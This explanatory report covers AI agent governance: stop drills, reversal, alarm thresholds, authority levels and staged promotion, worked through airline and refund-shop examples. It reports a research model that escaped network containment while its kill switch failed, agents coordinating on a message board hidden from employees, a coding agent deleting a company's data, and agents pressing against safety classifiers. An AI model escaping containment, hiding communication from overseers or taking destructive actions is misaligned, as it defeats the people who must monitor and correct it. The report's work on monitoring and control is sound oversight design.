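Spot checks on refunds the agent has already paid can show the airline that something is wrong. To put it right, the airline also needs someone with the power to switch the agent off, a switch that works, and staff who find and correct the wrong refunds. Governance maturity is an organisation's demonstrated ability to do such things. A policy that gives every agent an owner is worth little until the organisation has shown that staff can reach the owner, even at weekends, and get a decision.

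### Nine abilities and how to test them

The airline can test each part of its governance with a drill, as it does with aircraft evacuation. Some weaknesses are visible without a drill.

| What the company needs | Drill | Sign that it exists only on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of its agents | Take a day's payments, emails and database changes, pick out the ones that software made, and trace each to an agent on the list | Every entry dates from the week of the last audit |
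| A named owner | Report an invented fault outside office hours and time how long the owner takes to decide what to do | The owner is a committee, or needs permission to switch the agent off |
| Separate credentials with least privilege | In a test copy, use the agent's credentials to try something outside its job, then revoke them | The agent logs in as an employee |
| Usable logs | Ask someone outside the team to list everything the agent did to one booking | Only the engineers who built the agent can read them |
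| Monitoring | Send a harmless fault through the system without warning the staff on duty | Nobody can remember the last alert |
| A working stop | Halt the agent in the middle of a task and time it | Staff know where the button is but have never pressed it |
| Reversal | Restore a backup to a separate system and reverse a batch of test refunds | Backups run every night, but nobody has ever restored one |
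| Control of changes | Try to release a new instruction to the agent without testing it | The live instructions differ from the approved version |
| Incident review | Recreate the conditions of an old incident in a test copy | The only remedy in the report is to remind staff to be careful |

These drills cause little disruption. The agent handles 300 baggage refunds a day, so switching it off for ten minutes would delay about two of them. A senior manager should know about each drill in advance, but the people who would respond should not.

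Some of these abilities depend on others. If the agent logs in with an employee's account, the payment system records that the employee paid the refund, and revoking the login stops her work too. Giving the agent its own credentials lets the organisation identify which refunds the agent paid and stop it without locking out the employee.

Assigning responsibility for an agent is harder when several companies supply its parts. PocketOS got its coding tool, model and hosting from three different companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that such arrangements diffuse accountability and recommends defining everyone's responsibilities, including those of outside suppliers.

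A weakness in one part of governance matters less when another part can make up for it. A delay in stopping the agent is tolerable if the airline can undo everything the agent does in the meantime. The delay is much worse if the agent is emailing customers, because the airline can't take those emails back.

### Stopping the agent

On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the network filtering that should have kept it offline, and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

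In November OpenAI described a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. When a monitor finds a problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

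If someone had ordered such a stop on acknowledging the alert in September, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Noticing the problem would have taken almost all of the 19 minutes, so OpenAI would now gain more from faster detection than from a faster switch. Neither would have saved PocketOS, whose agent deleted the data in nine seconds. A company can deal with harm that fast only by preventing it or making it reversible.

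Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall a tool call the agent has already sent, so a payment on its way to the bank may still go through. The airline's stop should therefore block the agent's payment credentials as well as the model. A company that buys an agent from OpenAI shouldn't assume it gets a 35-second stop, because Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and OpenAI handles its customer services separately.

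If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it get no output until it recovers. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits refunds, where a false stop makes customers wait, better than it suits an agent that rebooks stranded passengers, where a breakdown at midnight could leave hundreds of people at the airport. The airline would need staff ready to take over the rebooking.

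A good drill stops the agent partway through a task. An agent that changes a flight may cancel the old booking before it makes the new one, so a stop between the two steps leaves the passenger without a seat. A drill that stops the agent between tasks would not reveal this problem. After the stop, somebody should find every half-finished task and complete or undo it.

### Undoing what it did

The reversal drill should assume that the agent has deleted everything it can delete. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data. An ordinary test restore could have succeeded while that volume existed, but a drill that treated the volume as lost would have exposed the problem. The people running the drill should record how long the restore takes and how much recent data is missing.

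Reversing a payment, however, often depends on the person who received it. The airline can look up how much of its past overpayments it recovered. If it usually gets back 60%, a $2,000 overpayment costs it about $800 plus the work of asking for the money. The airline should use that figure to decide which refunds to review, and shouldn't assume that a mistake costs nothing because the inventory of decisions marks it "reversible".

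### Choosing when an alarm sounds

The company also has to notice a fault that makes the agent a little worse at everything. Suppose an agent sorts customers' complaints and normally gets 3% of them wrong. Each week, staff audit 200 decisions chosen at random, so they expect to find six errors. An alarm that sounded at seven or more errors would go off by chance in 39% of normal weeks, and people would soon ignore it.

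If errors are independent, the chance of finding at least *k* errors in 200 decisions when the true error rate is *p* is

P(X ≥ *k*) = Σ C(200, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to 200.

With *p* = 0.03, this gives the false alarm rate. With *p* = 0.06, it gives the chance that the alarm sounds in a week when the error rate has doubled.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms in normal weeks | Chance of catching a doubled error rate each week |
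| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 errors | 8%, or about four a year | 77% |
| 12 errors | 2%, or about one a year | 54% |
| 14 errors | 0.3%, or about one every six years | 32% |

An alarm at 12 misses a doubled error rate nearly half the time in any one week, but the check is repeated weekly, so the alarm has a 79% chance of sounding within two weeks and a 90% chance within three. If the agent sorts 2,000 complaints a week, the doubling adds 60 errors a week, and an average of about 110 extra errors will have occurred by the time the alarm sounds. Lowering the alarm to 10 reduces that average to about 78 but adds three false alarms a year. The airline may not think that worthwhile for misfiled complaints.

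Auditing more decisions improves both figures. With 400 audited decisions a week and an alarm at 20 errors, false alarms still occur in about 2% of weeks, but the chance of catching a doubled error rate rises to 83%. Small changes remain hard to detect. If the error rate rises from 3% to 4%, the alarm at 12 errors sounds in only about 11% of weeks.

The airline should also base the alarm on the error rate that its own auditors find. Suppose the 3% came from careful testing before release, and busy auditors recognise only 70% of errors. They will then find about four errors in a normal week and eight or nine after the error rate doubles, so the alarm at 12 would catch the doubling in only about 14% of weeks. The airline should plant errors to check how many the auditors miss.

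### Alarms for a single action

Counting errors is too slow for some failures. If the complaints agent tries to delete a customer's account, the company should respond to the first attempt rather than wait for 11 more. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call, credential request and outside message through a checkpoint that the agent can't disable. Fixed rules block clearly forbidden actions, and a separate monitor looks for actions that are ordinary individually but together don't fit the task. The response should grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. Pan and colleagues caution that it is still difficult to tell from a trace what kind of fault occurred and where.

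Monitoring can also fail because it covers too little. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face hack, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed. OpenAI told Fortune that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only the "highest risk workloads". Focusing on dangerous work is sensible when attention is scarce, but it requires knowing in advance which work is dangerous. In case it misjudges this, the airline can include a few randomly chosen traces from the agents doing its most routine work in every audit.

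The organisation also needs someone to respond to the agent's alerts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, covers how the company should justify continuing to train its most advanced models. A Chinese journalist, 卜, reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that under these guidelines a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. An airline could easily copy this for serious alerts, but doing the same for every minor alert would shut the agent down whenever the person on duty was away.

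### Why a count of incidents is misleading

To tell whether its agents are becoming more reliable, a company has to record how many decisions they make as well as how many incidents they cause. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with driverless-car tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Companies had to report disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The mileage in this table is calculated from the published counts and rates.

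| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate of the four companies, even though it had the most disengagements. It had nearly four times as many as Zoox, but its cars drove about 28 times as far, so they left autonomous mode about a seventh as often per mile. The counts can't support any ranking because they don't account for distance. The rates do, but they don't prove that Waymo's cars were the safest, since a disengagement isn't a crash and the companies may have driven on different kinds of road.

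The trend in a company's rate can also give a different picture from its level. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, enough to more than halve it in a year, and Pony AI's fell by about 14% a month. Zoox's rate showed no clear trend, though the company had driven too little for anyone to be sure.

For an agent, the equivalent of mileage could be hours of work, tool calls or decisions, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a new version of the refund agent makes 40 tool calls per claim instead of 20 and gets the same share of claims wrong. Its errors per tool call have halved, but customers are no better off. The airline should measure errors per claim, because it wants the agent to get claims right.

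### Changes that void earlier tests

Pan and colleagues want companies to record every change to a system and retest whatever it affects, because a reliability claim is no longer valid once the system changes. This includes improvements, since a better part can still disrupt whatever depended on the old one.

Suppose the airline's agent sends a refund request to staff for review whenever its confidence is below 80%. The airline then switches to a more accurate model that states higher confidence in everything. The agent makes fewer errors, but it also sends fewer of them to staff, so more may reach customers. Testing the old model couldn't have revealed this.

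Changing the instructions can have side effects too. If the airline tells the agent to be sympathetic to bereaved customers, the agent might write kinder messages, or it might start waiving the 30-day limit. A new version of a tool can increase the agent's authority without anyone deciding to. A booking tool that could only read records may gain a delete function, and the agent will be able to use it unless somebody has restricted the credentials.

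Agents can also change themselves. One that keeps notes from earlier tasks may behave differently in June than in January, even though nobody has changed its instructions. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version, with independent tests and a person's approval if the change is consequential.

The airline doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. Ticket refunds needed about 2,100 clean cases, and if staff needed that many again each time they corrected a bad sentence in the instructions, they would probably leave it uncorrected. A new payment tool mainly affects claims that lead to payment, so retesting can focus on those. A new model could affect everything, so it needs the full test.

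Running the old and new versions on the same cases also means that a retest needs fewer cases. Suppose the old version gets 6 of 300 yes-or-no decisions wrong and the new one gets 14 wrong. Separately, these results are inconclusive, because the 95% intervals for the two error rates (0.9% to 4.3% and 2.8% to 7.7%) overlap. But if the two versions share four of these errors, they disagree on 12 cases, and the new one is wrong in ten of them. If the versions were equally good, the new one would be wrong in at least ten of those 12 cases only about 2% of the time. The airline therefore has good reason to keep the old version while it finds out what went wrong.

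### Learning from an incident

After a useful incident review, the organisation changes something and checks that the change worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its tests before deployment hadn't covered, and paused access. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

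This response is better than a warning to be careful, but a review mostly prevents the failures that reviewers have studied. Two months later, a different research model got through the gap in OpenAI's network filtering.

OpenAI's September guidelines also require tamper-proof records of agents' actions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. As 卜 describes them, they call for someone outside the training team to write a dissenting report on the safety case, the written argument that a training run is safe enough. Each senior leader who reviews the safety case can veto the run. OpenAI is to publish the findings after a serious incident. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they show its intentions more than its abilities. A small business doesn't need several executives with vetoes, but it could ask one person from another team to argue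 against its explanation of an incident.

Checking whether a repair worked takes more data than people expect. If there were eight incidents in 10,000 decisions before the repair and four in the next 10,000, the repair may still have done nothing, because a fall at least that large would then happen by chance about 19% of the time. Investigators can check more directly by recreating the original conditions many times in a test copy, as long as they have identified those conditions correctly.

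### Responsibility in a team of agents

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, and it may then be unclear which agent, if any, should make sure the whole result is safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to single agents and to nine-agent teams running on the same model, each with a project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily. The agents knew both goals and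 had to choose between them.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models in the study, but its teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than its single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the team did on a different task.

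The traces suggest an explanation for the sepsis result. The coders tended to stick to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more of the cases than teams' did, and the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the recommender less well.

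The remedy that worked best was for the project manager to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to change any file, and to write a safety specification for everyone. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points on average, though the effect varied between models, and the specification alone raised it by 15. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task either.

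"Safer" here means only catching more cases. Because the goals conflicted, this generally meant spending more money, and a program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score. A company that adds a safety lead should also check how costs change. All the models came from Anthropic, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, classified the behaviours in the traces, so the results may not carry over to other companies' models.

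The study did find a similar pattern in a different task, writing consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, teams that had an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent.

An airline that uses a team of agents should probably appoint one of them as safety lead, but it still needs a human owner because the lead runs on the same model as the others, may share their mistakes, and can't answer to a court or a customer. The human owner also needs knowledge of the whole system and the power to change it, which seem to have made the lead effective.

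### What the published frameworks ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Pan and colleagues summarise its four functions. "Govern" covers accountability and control of changes, "map" covers the context in which the system operates, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers reducing risks and continuing to improve. A more recent NIST draft adds a method for evaluating AI systems, from setting objectives to questioning the resulting evidence.

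The framework is voluntary, covers every kind of AI, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It would give the airline good questions to ask, but not the error rate at which to stop its agent.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its requirements include a policy, clear roles, risk assessments, internal audits and correction of problems. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it, so customers don't have to rely only on the company's word. But the certificate covers the company's management system and doesn't show that a particular agent works well or that anyone has tested its stop button.

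Singapore's framework is the only one of the three that deals specifically with agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced it in January, and IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates what an agent can do from how independently it decides, much like the distinction between authority and autonomy. It covers limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

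IMDA's advice is more concrete than NIST's. It recommends giving agents their own managed identities, limiting their access to tools, requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, releasing agents gradually, and controlling changes so that small ones don't have outsized effects. It also accepts that people can't continuously supervise large numbers of agents, which should reassure companies that fear having to approve every action.

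To guard against automation bias, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A very short response time is a useful warning, but a low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. The framework's executive summary doesn't mention practising a stop or reviewing incidents, so a manager who used the summary as a checklist would miss two of the nine abilities. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

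### Whether readiness scores mean fewer incidents

Readiness surveys tend to measure confidence. Most respondents in the Gartner and Cloud Security Alliance surveys expressed confidence about their agents, although most had also had an incident. Interviewers can't directly test whether a company can stop an agent, but they would learn more by asking when it last stopped one and how long that took than by asking how ready it feels.

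A maturity score would be much more useful if companies with high scores went on to have fewer incidents per decision. Showing this requires records of what agents did as well as what went wrong, and Pan and colleagues report that no repository yet collects field failures together with the amount of work the agents were doing. They describe even widely recommended practices, such as limiting an agent's permissions, as sound engineering "rather than controls with quantified effects on field reliability". This is a reason to doubt precise promises, such as a consultant's claim that moving up one level of maturity will halve a company's incidents. The practices may still work. Revoking a credential that can delete a database plainly prevents one kind of disaster, even if nobody has measured the effect across companies.

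Comparing reported incidents could make good governance look harmful. For example, a well-run company's agents might make 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, of which the company detects 80. A badly run company's agents might make 100 errors in 20,000 decisions, of which the company detects 10. The well-run company would report 0.8 incidents per 1,000 decisions and the badly run one 0.5, although the badly run company's true error rate is five times as high. Researchers would have to audit a random sample of decisions at both companies to estimate the real difference.

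Averaging the scores for the nine abilities can also hide a complete failure in one of them. An airline that scores zero on stopping its agent and ten out of ten on the other eight abilities still averages 8.9.

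## Setting, raising and withdrawing the agent's authority

An agent should have no more authority than its reliability, its explainability and the organisation's governance can each support. Suppose an airline's agent tests well enough to pay refunds autonomously (Gartner's level 4) and staff can reconstruct its decisions, but nobody has practised stopping it. It should stay at level 3, where a person approves each action.

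The company should apply this rule separately to each kind of action, so the same agent might be at level 4 for stating baggage allowances and level 2 for cancelling flights. The rule sets only the maximum level. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying business agents, requires technical support, legal permission and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk, and treats none as proof of the others. An agent that passes every test may still be illegal to use or save too little money to be worthwhile.

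### Why an average isn't good enough

Averaging an agent's three scores can hide a serious weakness in one of them. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested a similar method on 174 invented changes to a program, half of which broke a rule. Three detectors looked for problems such as a password in the code or a file outside the permitted folders. A scoring rule, based on an example in a software vendor's documentation, gave the detectors weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refused a change if the total reached 0.6. No detector could reach 0.6 alone, and the rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. A second rule, which refused a change if any detector went off, let through none of the 63.

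Lowering the threshold far enough corrects the scoring rule. Zabolotnii proves that, for detectors with only yes-or-no outputs, the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. A single failure then triggers a refusal, whatever its weight.

Neither rule can catch a problem that no detector covers. When OpenAI's Codex wrote 124 new cases without seeing the detectors, the strict rule and the corrected scoring rule both let through the same 35 of 79 bad changes. Some of those were flaws in the test or problems the detectors weren't meant to find, but 16 were real gaps. Likewise, taking the lowest of three scores doesn't protect a company from a weakness it never measured.

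Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes the geometric mean of four scores as a compromise. If an agent scores 95, 95, 95 and 10, the ordinary average is 74, the geometric mean is 54 and the minimum is 10. A weak score lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, but 54 still suggests a mediocre agent rather than one with a serious defect. Bousetouane, who works for a company that makes agent-testing software, therefore adds hard blocks, which prevent release whatever the score, and treats missing evidence as a reason to block. These blocks have most of the effect of the lowest-level rule.

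An agent with a low score can still be used in some cases. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a robot that averages 857 but scores 720, below the threshold, for coping with unfamiliar situations. The robot may still be used under closer supervision.

### When one strength makes up for another

The rule looks too strict for some agents. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that an agent rewriting a payment system can merit more autonomy than one writing documentation, if the payment code has strong tests and is easy to roll back, and the documentation has no agreed source to check it against. Good tests can expose a coding mistake within minutes, whereas a wrong instruction in a manual might mislead readers for months.

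Claude Code's automatic mode similarly lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without any check. Anthropic's reason is that the user can review those edits through version control. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as changing files outside the project.

These cases fit the rule if the company takes its safeguards into account when it judges each kind of evidence. A 3% error rate might support only level 3 if every error permanently deletes a customer's records, but level 4 if anyone can restore them in a minute. A company could excuse almost any weakness this way, so before it accepts that a strength makes up for a weakness, it should check that the strength limits the same loss and that somebody has tested it. A working backup makes up for being slow to stop an agent that deletes records, but not one that emails the customer list to a stranger. Good logs don't make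 up for it in either case, because they only record the damage.

Explainability is sometimes unnecessary. People may be unable to explain how an agent chose its settings for compressing a website's images, but a program can compare each image with the original, and no customer will need to contest the result. Applying the lowest-level rule literally would limit this agent's authority for no benefit.

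The rule also assumes that less authority is safer, which isn't true when waiting does harm. If a bank's agent detects a stolen card at midnight and has to wait until morning for approval to freeze it, the thief has all night to spend. Freezing a card by mistake is annoying, but the bank can unfreeze it after a phone call. The bank could reasonably let the agent freeze cards on weaker evidence than it requires for most actions, and still require a person to unfreeze them.

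### Evidence for each level

The table gives one reasonable set of requirements for a business agent. The thresholds marked † are judgments, not established standards.

| Level | Reliability | Explainability | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Observe | At least 90% of sampled answers correct†; no access to other people's data in tests | Each answer links to its source | A named owner and usage logs |
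| 2. Advise | At least 95% of recommendations correct†, with costly mistakes counted separately | Users can check a recommendation in the time they have | Users can report errors, and the owner acts on the reports |
| 3. Act with approval | Affordable losses after review; reviewers stop at least half of planted errors† | The approval screen states what the action will do | The system being changed refuses any action that nobody has approved |
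| 4. Act autonomously | Upper bound on the error rate below the break-even rate for review; no serious violation in tests with forced faults | Staff can reconstruct all of 59 sampled decisions that people might contest† | Somebody can stop the agent at any hour; stop, reversal and alarm drills passed in the past three months† |

The break-even rate isn't marked because the company calculates it from its own costs, although its estimate of the average loss may involve some guesswork.

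Some industries set numerical limits on failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Nobody has established comparable figures for refund agents. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, but leaves engineers to choose the numbers. *Soei* (2026), which proposes evidence for five levels of coding agent, requires several measures to meet a "target" without giving its value.

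The requirements should still get stricter as people do less checking. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works on its own. A company that chooses a different number should record it, and who chose it, before the tests.

### A refund agent from start to finish

An online shop receives 50,000 refund requests a year. Its agent got 15 of 500 test requests wrong, an error rate of 3%, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 4.9%. A review costs $2, and reviewers caught 70% of planted errors. For simplicity, we assume that each error loses the whole refund.

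Reviewing a refund saves money when the error rate times the catch rate times the loss exceeds the cost of the review. At a 3% error rate, that is true for refunds above $2 ÷ (0.03 × 0.7), or about $95. At 4.9%, it is true above $2 ÷ (0.049 × 0.7), or about $58. The true rate could be close to 4.9%, so the shop rounds $58 down and lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without review.

Suppose 35,000 of the requests are for $50 or less and average $25, while the other 15,000 average $200.

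| What staff review | Cost of reviews | Losses at a 3% error rate | Total at 3% | Total at 4.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $116,250 | $116,250 | $189,875 |
| Everything | $100,000 | $34,875 | $134,875 | $156,963 |
| Refunds above $50 | $30,000 | $53,250 | $83,250 | $116,975 |

Whether reviewing every refund is cheaper than reviewing none depends on an error rate the shop doesn't know precisely. Reviewing only refunds above $50 is cheapest at both error rates, and at 3% it saves about $52,000 a year compared with reviewing every refund.

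The table assumes the agent is equally accurate on small and large claims, and the shop can check this assumption. If 14 of the 15 errors were among 350 small claims, the error rate on those claims would be 4%, with an upper bound of about 6.6%, and the limit should be no more than about $43.

The payment system, not the prompt, has to enforce the $50 limit, and it should apply the limit to each order rather than each payment. The shop also needs a daily limit. The agent would normally pay about 96 small refunds a day, totaling $2,400, so a limit of $4,000 leaves room for busy days.

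Suppose staff can't reliably reconstruct why the agent refuses claims. Explainability then supports only level 3 for refusals, so a person confirms every refusal, whatever the amount. If the agent would refuse a tenth of the small claims, this adds 3,500 reviews a year at a cost of $7,000, and the shop still saves about $45,000.

If nobody can stop the agent or recover its payments, the shop should require approval for every refund. The yearly saving of $52,000 depends on the agent making mistakes at the same rate as in tests. If a change at the payment provider made it pay people who were owed nothing, the shop could lose up to $4,000 a day, which would cancel the year's saving in 13 days. Reviewers would miss some errors, but no refund would go out without their approval, so a fault on Friday evening couldn't drain the account by Monday if nobody worked that weekend. Once somebody is on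 call and has passed a stop drill, the shop can restore the $50 limit. The on-call cover and drill would probably cost much less than $52,000.

### Raising authority in stages

Each stage should provide evidence for deciding whether to give the agent more authority. The shop's agent would start with a trial in which it decides real claims but can't pay them. It would then pay refunds that staff approve. This stage would last long enough to test the agent with the live payment system and to test the reviewers with planted errors. Next, the agent could pay refunds of up to $20 without approval while staff audit a random sample, and finally refunds of up to $50.

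Utah is trying a similar approach for a much more serious decision. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an agent made by Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce says in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the agent must show "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second can begin.

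Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when the pilot was still in phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* adds that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician.

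In phase two, the 9% of prescriptions for which physicians wanted a laboratory result would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone asked for it. That is a good reason to have stayed in phase one, although wanting a result doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. Even if 250 patients had no serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 also had none, that upper limit could fall to about 0.24%, but by then any mistakes would have reached patients.

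The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal-medicine doctors and students, wrote to Utah's medical board in June to express concern and ask for strong safeguards that preserve physician oversight. But the pilot exists partly because some patients struggle to find or afford a doctor. Comparing the agent only with a careful physician would understate its benefits, because a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for approval is also at risk.

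Several frameworks make promotion harder than demotion. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework starts each agent as a read-only "Intern". To be promoted, the agent must pass five gates: performance, security, business value, incident record and governance sign-off. Any significant incident demotes it automatically. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for each of an agent's skills, in which a person must authorise every promotion but the system demotes the agent automatically.

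Weber and Taneja's formula allows an agent to be promoted only if staff correct a smaller share of its outputs than they did three test periods earlier. An agent that never needed correcting could therefore never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A fixed limit on the error rate would avoid this. Weber and Taneja do recognise a more common problem, that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors from time to time.

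### When to reduce authority

The company should decide in advance which events reduce the agent's authority, because during an incident the people who rely on the agent will have reasons to keep it running.

| Event | Immediate response | What restores the agent's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alarm about the error rate | Every refund waits for approval | Staff find the cause, and a new sample meets the limit |
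| A serious violation, such as paying the wrong customer deliberately chosen by an attacker | The agent loses its payment credentials | Staff fix the fault and recreate the attack in a test copy |
| A new model, instruction or tool | The new version starts in a trial while the old one carries on | The new version passes tests on the claims it could affect |
| The owner leaves | Every refund waits for approval | A new owner accepts the job and completes a stop drill |

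Some of these responses will turn out to be unnecessary. For the shop, going back to approval costs about $190 a day in reviews, which is reasonable for a few days of investigation. If the error rate turns out to have doubled to 6%, reviews are worth their cost for refunds above about $48, so the shop could just lower its limit from $50 to $45. But it shouldn't assume this on the first day, when nobody knows whether the fault is getting worse.

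An agent's authority may also need to be reduced even when the agent itself hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, those tests no longer apply, and the agent might have to trade smaller amounts, wait for approval or only make recommendations. Its authority can be restored when new evidence supports doing so.

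Shajari also points out that an agent's authority can be reduced while an approved action is still waiting. If the system approves and queues an order, and the agent's trading limit falls before the order goes out, a program that treats the order as approved will carry it out anyway. Shajari's solution numbers each version of the agent's authority and checks the number again at the moment of the trade. The shop's payment system should similarly check the current limit when the money moves. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, but the problem is easy to reproduce in any system with a queue.

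An agent can also lose authority during a task. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic's classifier can block an action and instruct the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and prompts the user to decide what to do. If no user is available, it ends the session. A single mistaken block therefore disrupts the work little, but an agent that keeps trying to get past the blocks soon has to stop.

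### What happened when companies changed an agent's authority

Few companies have published error rates from before and after such a change. Anthropic has released some of the most useful figures, including the comparison between manual approval and its classifier. It also reported that the classifier's first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a second stage reduced interruptions by cutting the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real cases missed to 17%.

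The value of that exchange depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would block about 7,800 more harmless actions for each extra dangerous one it caught. That would infuriate someone editing a website, but it might be worthwhile for an agent that can reach a production database, since a blocked agent usually just tries another way.

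When Anthropic gave the agent more autonomy through automatic mode, it also restricted the agent's authority in one respect. When a user turns on the mode, the software suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code without a check. Many users had set up such rules for convenience while approving other actions by hand.

Accounts of companies that narrowed an agent's authority are less precise. Fortune (2025) reports that McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI ordering at its drive-throughs after mistakes that included adding bacon to ice cream and giving a customer 260 Chicken McNuggets. These examples don't show how often the system was wrong. Customers can also correct an absurd order at the window, so the mistakes may have embarrassed the company more than they harmed it.

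In a 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells customer-communication software, about three-quarters of large companies had rolled back or shut down at least one customer-facing agent. Customer Experience Dive reports that 81% of those with mature governance had done so. Nearly a third of companies said the leading cause was exposure of customer data. Sixteen percent said they couldn't diagnose what had gone wrong, which supports treating explainability as a separate condition.

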